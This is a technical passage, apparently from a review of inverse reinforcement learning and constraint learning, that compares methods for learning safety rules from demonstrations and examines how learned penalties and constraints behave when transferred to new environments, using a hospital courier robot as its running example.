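| Task | No constraint (SAC) | SafeQIL | Anwar's method, setting 1 | Anwar's method, setting 2 | Variational | GAIL |
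|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 23.2 / 63 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
| Circle | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 28.4 / 178 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| Buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 0.3 / 222 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
| Pushing | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 0.0 / 203 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

The human demonstrator had a safety cost of zero on all four tasks and earned rewards of 11.4, 24.3, 14.1 and 7.5. Only the variational method came close to matching both the cost and the reward, and only on the circle task. SafeQIL had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task, but it earned negative rewards on the last two. Its cost on the button task was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

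To compare the trade-offs, Papadopoulos and Vouros divided the percentage cut in cost by the percentage loss of reward, both relative to SAC without constraints. By this measure, SafeQIL was best only on the goal task, where it reduced cost by 30 per cent and reward by 81 per cent. The variational method was best on the circle task and GAIL on the other two. With a penalty for variation between seeds, SafeQIL was also best on the button task.

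GAIL's results suggest that a method without the task reward can compete with methods that are given it. But SafeQIL and GAIL used SAC, while the ICRL methods used PPO, so the choice of optimiser again affects the comparison. On the goal task, the variational method had a cost of 63, compared with 57 to 61 for PPO without any constraint, so the learned constraint brought no visible benefit.

When the researchers collected up to eight times as many demonstrations on the goal and pushing tasks, nearly all the methods became less safe, less effective or less stable, although GAIL partly recovered with the largest dataset. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so the training data contained different actions in similar states. Methods with several rewards are designed to sort mixed behaviour of this kind, but the researchers didn't test any of them.

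### Position limits and experts with one aim

The benchmark only limits where its robots may go, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may need more complicated constraints. A hard limit on position is also easy to express as a penalty, so the theory predicts little difference between reward corrections and ICRL on these tasks. A difference would be more likely to appear in a test where the courier may use the ward on only three trips in ten, or must collect a signature first.

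The benchmark's experts are trained agents that each maximise one reward, and the learners receive that same reward as their nominal reward. A hospital would have to guess what its couriers want, and could guess wrong. Plain IRL doesn't need this guess, but the benchmark can't show whether that would help, because its nominal reward is always right.

Shah and colleagues tested experts who share a rule but want different things, but only on small grids. A comparable test on the robots or the motorway is also still missing.

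## What happens in a new environment

Liu and colleagues tested each robot in the environment where it had learned. But a hospital may want to apply what it learned from its couriers to new conditions, such as a robot with better brakes, new errands, or unusually urgent samples. These changes alter how much the robot could gain by going through the children's ward, or how easily it can stay out of it. A reward or constraint that reproduced the couriers' trips perfectly may then lead the robot to make trips that no courier would make.

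### Penalties that never stop growing

Suppose none of 100 logged trips goes through the ward, although that route takes six minutes, the corridor eight and the basement nine. A researcher keeps the reward of minus one per minute and fits a penalty of w minutes for each pass through the ward. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability that all 100 trips avoid the ward is

1 / (1 + 5.4 exp(−w))¹⁰⁰

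where 5.4 is the odds of taking the ward route when there is no penalty.

| Penalty (minutes) | Probability that no trip uses the ward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 97.6% |
| 15 | 99.98% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

A larger penalty always fits better, so its final size usually depends on regularisation, a term that discourages large weights. If the researcher subtracts κw²/2 from the logarithm of the likelihood, the penalty is 4.7 minutes with κ = 1 and 8.7 minutes with κ = 0.01. With κ = 1 and ten times as many trips, it is 6.7 minutes, although the hospital's rule is the same in all three cases.

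On ordinary trips, a robot with either of the first two penalties stays out of the ward at least 95 per cent of the time. If urgent samples make each minute count three times as much, the robot with the smaller penalty goes through the ward on 78 per cent of trips, and the robot with the larger penalty does so on 6 per cent. A regularisation setting that the researcher may have chosen for numerical convenience can therefore determine how often the robot risks waking the children.

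The same problem arises in reward corrections for robots. Instead of a fixed cap, Hugessen and colleagues used a term that discourages penalties only on what the expert did. Penalties on anything else can grow without limit, and they keep growing as long as the learner's policy still incurs them, so their final size depends partly on how training went.

### Features that fit by accident

The learned reward can also penalise the wrong feature. If the ward is the only place with a yellow floor, a penalty on yellow floors fits the log just as well as a penalty on the ward. In a wing where yellow marks the delivery lane, the robot would then avoid the lane it should use. A learned constraint based on floor colour would fail in the same way.

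In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such accidents in simulated robots. They fitted rewards to comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations. As in the maximum entropy formula, the probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, but there are only two trajectories to choose from. The preferences were generated from a known true reward, so the researchers could check the results against it. The trajectories came from a trained expert that acted at random between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, which gave good and bad examples of each task.

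The table shows results with 52,326 comparisons. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the learned reward predicted correctly.

| Task | Accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward gave its own bad policy a higher score than the good one, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124. Nearly all the training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards had usually meant getting closer. The learned reward kept increasing past the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation had been slightly correlated with success, and the robot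 folded its arm and spun.

Removing irrelevant measurements helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant to feeding. Leaving out relevant measurements was worse. When the reward couldn't depend on where the food was, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. When the answers to comparisons were noisy, a reward with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5 per cent. High accuracy on the kind of behaviour in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

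These robots failed without any change of environment, because maximising the reward took them to states that the data didn't cover. Many IRL methods partly guard against this by running the policy during training and comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations. If the robot moved the spoon behind the head, the next update would lower the reward there. But this correction ends with training, and in a new environment the robot can then reach states that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the training runs.

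*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and connects it with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents confused running right with getting the coin. As Tien and colleagues point out, this can happen even when an agent trains on the correct reward, so a perfect reward wouldn't prevent every failure in a new environment.

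### When breaking the rule pays more

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li, Liu and three other researchers compared how reward corrections and ICRL transfer to new environments. They excluded plain IRL because a wholly learned reward includes the old task. A reward that includes getting to the laboratory is no use for an errand to the pharmacy, but a correction or a cost can be combined with a new task reward.

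In the main example, one route passes through a forbidden state, and the expert takes a safe route around it. The learner fits a correction of −1 − β to the forbidden state, where β is any positive number, and then moves to a target environment with slightly different payoffs.

| | Unsafe route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Source, task reward | 2 | 1 |
| Source, with correction | 1 − β | 1 |
| Target, task reward | 2 + β | 1 − β |
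| Target, with correction | 1 | 1 − β |

The correction makes the safe route best in the source environment but not in the target, where the unsafe route has a higher reward. A hard constraint on the forbidden state rules out the unsafe route in both, however high its reward.

The example works because the correction is only just large enough in the source. The unsafe route's advantage in the target is 1 + 2β, so any correction larger than that would have worked there too. The researchers' numerical version is similar, with a grid of ten squares, a discount factor of 0.7, a goal worth 10 and a correction of −3 on the forbidden square. At the decisive junction, the unsafe move is worth 1.9 and the safe one 2.4. In the target, the goal is worth 20 and some moves go astray, so the unsafe move is worth 6.8 and the safe one 4.0. By the same arithmetic, a correction of −10 would have been enough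 in both environments. But the source demonstrations are equally consistent with −3 and −10, so a researcher who doesn't know the target can't tell how large the correction needs to be.

The researchers also derived general conditions under which a correction fails. In a new environment, changes in task rewards, transition probabilities and expert behaviour shift the long-run value of each action. If the value of a forbidden action rises enough relative to the others, the agent takes it. A hard constraint still rules out any action with a positive learned cost, however much these values shift.

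This guarantee covers only actions that break the rule and would have earned the expert extra reward in both environments. If the archive is closed but none of the old errands led past it, a robot will go in when a new errand leads past it. The theory also assumes that the source and target environments have the same states and actions, so it covers a building where the payoffs change or the floors become slippery, but not a second hospital with a different floor plan.

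### Corrections need less data

Corrections have an advantage in the source environment. The researchers considered a learner that can ask, for any state and action, where the action leads and what the expert would do. They bounded the number of queries sufficient to estimate the set of feasible corrections or costs to within an error ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

corrections: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

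costs: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and σ grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks. Apart from R and σ, the bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This is about 11 with a discount factor of 0.7, 100 with 0.9 and 10,000 with 0.99.

The extra queries identify which unused actions would have earned the expert more. Learning corrections doesn't require this information. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL always needs more data. An error in a correction may also matter less than an error of the same size in a cost.

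### Four grids and a running robot

The researchers tested both methods on four grids of 49 squares. The goal gave the only reward, which was 1 in the source and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the targets. Entering a forbidden square had a cost of 1. In the source, 5 per cent of moves were random, compared with 10 per cent in the targets. The corrections reproduced the expert's behaviour in the source sooner than the learned costs did. In the targets, the corrections led to policies that entered forbidden squares, while the learned costs kept the agent out of them and let it earn about as much reward as the expert.

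These results confirm the theory, but the test put corrections at a disadvantage. When the goal is the only source of reward, raising its value from 1 to 7 is like changing the unit of reward. If the transition probabilities had stayed the same, multiplying the correction by 7 would have restored the original behaviour exactly. Someone who knows that the unit has changed can rescale the correction this way, but doing so would be wrong if the courier merely dislikes disturbing the children and the samples really have become seven times as urgent.

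The researchers also tested both methods on HalfCheetah, the running robot with a limit on going backwards. In the target environment, rewards were 10 per cent higher and every measurement contained random noise. With the correction, the agent again learned to avoid violations sooner in the source environment, but it still committed them in the target, where the learned cost worked better. The changes were small, which makes this failure more worrying than those on the grids. But the researchers changed the rewards and the measurements together, so we can't tell which caused it, and they trained only three times on one robot.

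In all these tests, the experts obeyed a constraint by design. If they had instead traded violations against reward at a fixed rate, the right behaviour in the target environment would have been to break the rule more often as the payoff rose. In that case, it would have made more sense to transfer the corrections than the constraint.

### Three trips in ten, at a higher payoff

For example, when the courier has a budget of three short cuts in ten and the short cut is worth 1, a correction of −1.85 reproduces her behaviour under the maximum entropy model. The hospital then changes what the short cut is worth.

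| Value of the short cut | Share of short cuts with the correction | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 76% | 30% |

At a value of 3, the short cut is worth 3 − 1.85 = 1.15 more than the corridor, which gives odds of about three to one, or a 76 per cent chance of taking the short cut. That would be the right prediction if 1.85 measured a real dislike, but it is more than double the limit for a courier with a budget. With the correction of −1.08 fitted for a more consistent courier (β = 10), the robot would take the short cut almost every time.

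Learned costs are less reliable under a budget than under a hard constraint. According to *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes in the task reward and in the transition probabilities both affect whether a transferred correction is safe, while only changes in the transition probabilities affect whether a transferred cost is safe. On one of the grids, with a budget of 0.015, corrections were safe when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned costs were safe at all six values.

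The researchers also give a case where the learned cost fails. Suppose the true cost of a forbidden square is 1 and the budget is 0.8, leaving aside a discount factor that applies to both. A learned cost of 0.85 explains the expert's detour just as well, because it also exceeds the budget. In the target environment, the move into the square fails one time in ten. The expected true cost of the short route is then 0.9, which exceeds the budget, but the expected learned cost is about 0.77, which does not, so the agent takes the short route.

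### Using a correction as a cost

In response to these results, Hugessen and colleagues argue that learning a correction instead of a cost loses nothing in transfer. By their equivalence theorem, a learned correction is the same as a learned cost up to a scale factor. A user can therefore take the correction out of the reward, treat it as a cost in the new environment, and let the algorithm find a new multiplier.

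This works in the simplest cases. In the two-route example, a correction of −1 − β becomes a cost of 1 + β, and a budget of zero rules out the unsafe route however high its reward. In the courier's case, the correction becomes a cost of 1.85 per short cut. Her average cost in the log is 0.3 × 1.85, or about 0.55 per trip, which becomes the budget. When the short cut's value rises to 3, the multiplier rises from 1 to about 2.1, and the robot still takes the short cut on 30 per cent of trips. The user needs to keep the courier's average cost as well as the correction, because the budget can't be worked out from the correction alone.

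In general, the correction must also have the right form. A bonus for the safe route can explain the demonstrations just as well as a penalty on the unsafe one, but it can't serve as a cost. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this by steering the learned term towards positive costs. Small errors are harder to eliminate. A mistaken penalty of 0.05 on the corridor hardly matters in a reward, but as a cost with a budget of zero, it prohibits using the corridor. Errors like this may explain why robots earned so little reward with GAIL-Constraint's network in Anwar and colleagues' transfer test.

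The reply is right that much of the difference depends on whether the robot treats the learned number as a fixed penalty or as a quantity whose total must stay under a limit. The experiments in *Understanding Constraint Inference* transferred corrections only as fixed penalties, so they don't refute the reply.

### A constraint that depends on the brakes

Learned constraints can also depend on the environment they came from. Suppose a courier is pushing a heavy trolley towards the forbidden ward at two metres per second and can slow down by half a metre per second every second, so she needs four metres to stop. If she is three metres from the door at full speed, she hasn't entered the ward yet but can no longer avoid it. A competent courier never gets into that situation, so a learner will mark it as forbidden along with the ward.

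Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens in general in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. In control engineering, the failure set is the set of states where the rule is already broken. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which nothing the system does is guaranteed to avoid failure. It includes the failure set and grows as the system becomes harder to steer or stop. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, so both constraints have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish between them.

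Their proof follows one exact round of constraint learning:

1. The learner starts without constraints and uses a maximum entropy policy, so it visits every state at least occasionally.
2. The best classifier for separating its states from the expert's gives each state the cost ln(L / E), where L is how often the learner visits it and E is how often the expert does.
3. The expert never enters the tube, so E is zero there and the cost is infinite.
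4. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the cost is finite everywhere else. The forbidden region is then exactly the tube.

The infinite cost is the same unbounded penalty described earlier. In practice, the researchers limited the network's output to between −1 and 1. Step 4 is a strong assumption when the demonstrations cover a single task, but it is more plausible when they cover many. Any safe state that no expert visits also gets an infinite cost.

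The researchers tested the result on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive round a circular obstacle. One could change speed and turn about twice as sharply as the other. They used Kim and colleagues' method with about 200 start-goal pairs for each car, and computed the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the forbidden region was larger for the less agile car. The errors came partly from places the demonstrations covered poorly.

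Qadri and colleagues add that researchers often test constraint learning on agile robots, whose tube is almost the same as the failure set. Such tests can make it seem that the learner has found the rule itself.

A constraint learned from a sluggish system is too strict for an agile one. A robot with brakes four times as good as the trolley's needs only one metre to stop, but the trolley's constraint would make it start slowing down four metres from the door. If the laboratory entrance is two metres from the ward, the robot must approach it more slowly than necessary. A constraint learned from a perfectly agile system doesn't cause this problem, because it describes the failure set and the planner can allow for the new robot's brakes.

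The researchers also argue that a constraint from a moderately agile system would be too strict for a less agile one, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. A less agile vehicle that can still avoid failure can do so without ever entering its own tube. That tube contains the moderately agile vehicle's tube, so staying out of the smaller tube adds no restriction.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the rule itself by learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. For the trolley and the robot, this would still forbid the last metre before the door as well as the ward, so the result is only as precise as the most agile demonstrator allows. Another option is to learn from features that don't depend on the dynamics, such as "inside the ward". The usual argument that rewards transfer well also relies on such features. A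 reward correction fitted to raw positions and speeds would probably depend on the trolley's brakes, just as the learned constraint does.

For some purposes, the tube is what the user needs. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on the result to design a safety filter, which overrides a controller before the system reaches a state from which it can't stay safe. The tube's dependence on the system that produced the demonstrations is not a problem here, because the filter runs on that same system.

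### Forbidding too much

Forbidding everything the expert didn't do does no harm in the source environment, because the expert's route remains open. In a new environment, it can leave the robot with no permitted route. For example, if the learner has forbidden the basement because no logged trip went there, a robot that has to fetch linen from the basement cannot do so without violating the constraint.

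An excessive reward correction does less damage here. If it mistakenly put a five-minute penalty on the basement, the robot would still fetch the linen, because it has no alternative. Corrections therefore tend to fail by letting the robot enter areas it should avoid when the reward is high, while learned constraints tend to fail by keeping it out of areas it should enter. For a rule that protects patients, a hospital may prefer that the robot be wrongly kept out, since staff can rescue a stranded robot, unless it is carrying blood for an operation.

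Habits such as walking round the chapel also make the constraint too broad. The safety-filter study assumes that the expert follows a known reference controller unless safety requires a departure. If the expert departs for any other reason, the learner forbids safe states that the controller would have visited.

*Understanding Constraint Inference* gives conditions under which a learned cost leads to nearly the best permitted reward in a new environment. The true rule must be the same in both environments, and the transition probabilities must be similar. The learned cost must also work well with the new task reward under the old transition probabilities, and the agent must behave randomly enough to reach every permitted state. These conditions are worth checking before transferring a constraint, but the paper's bound on the shortfall in reward is too loose to use. In a building with 50 places,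 four directions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies one of the errors by more than a billion billion, even if the combined reward never exceeds 1 and randomness has a weight of 1.
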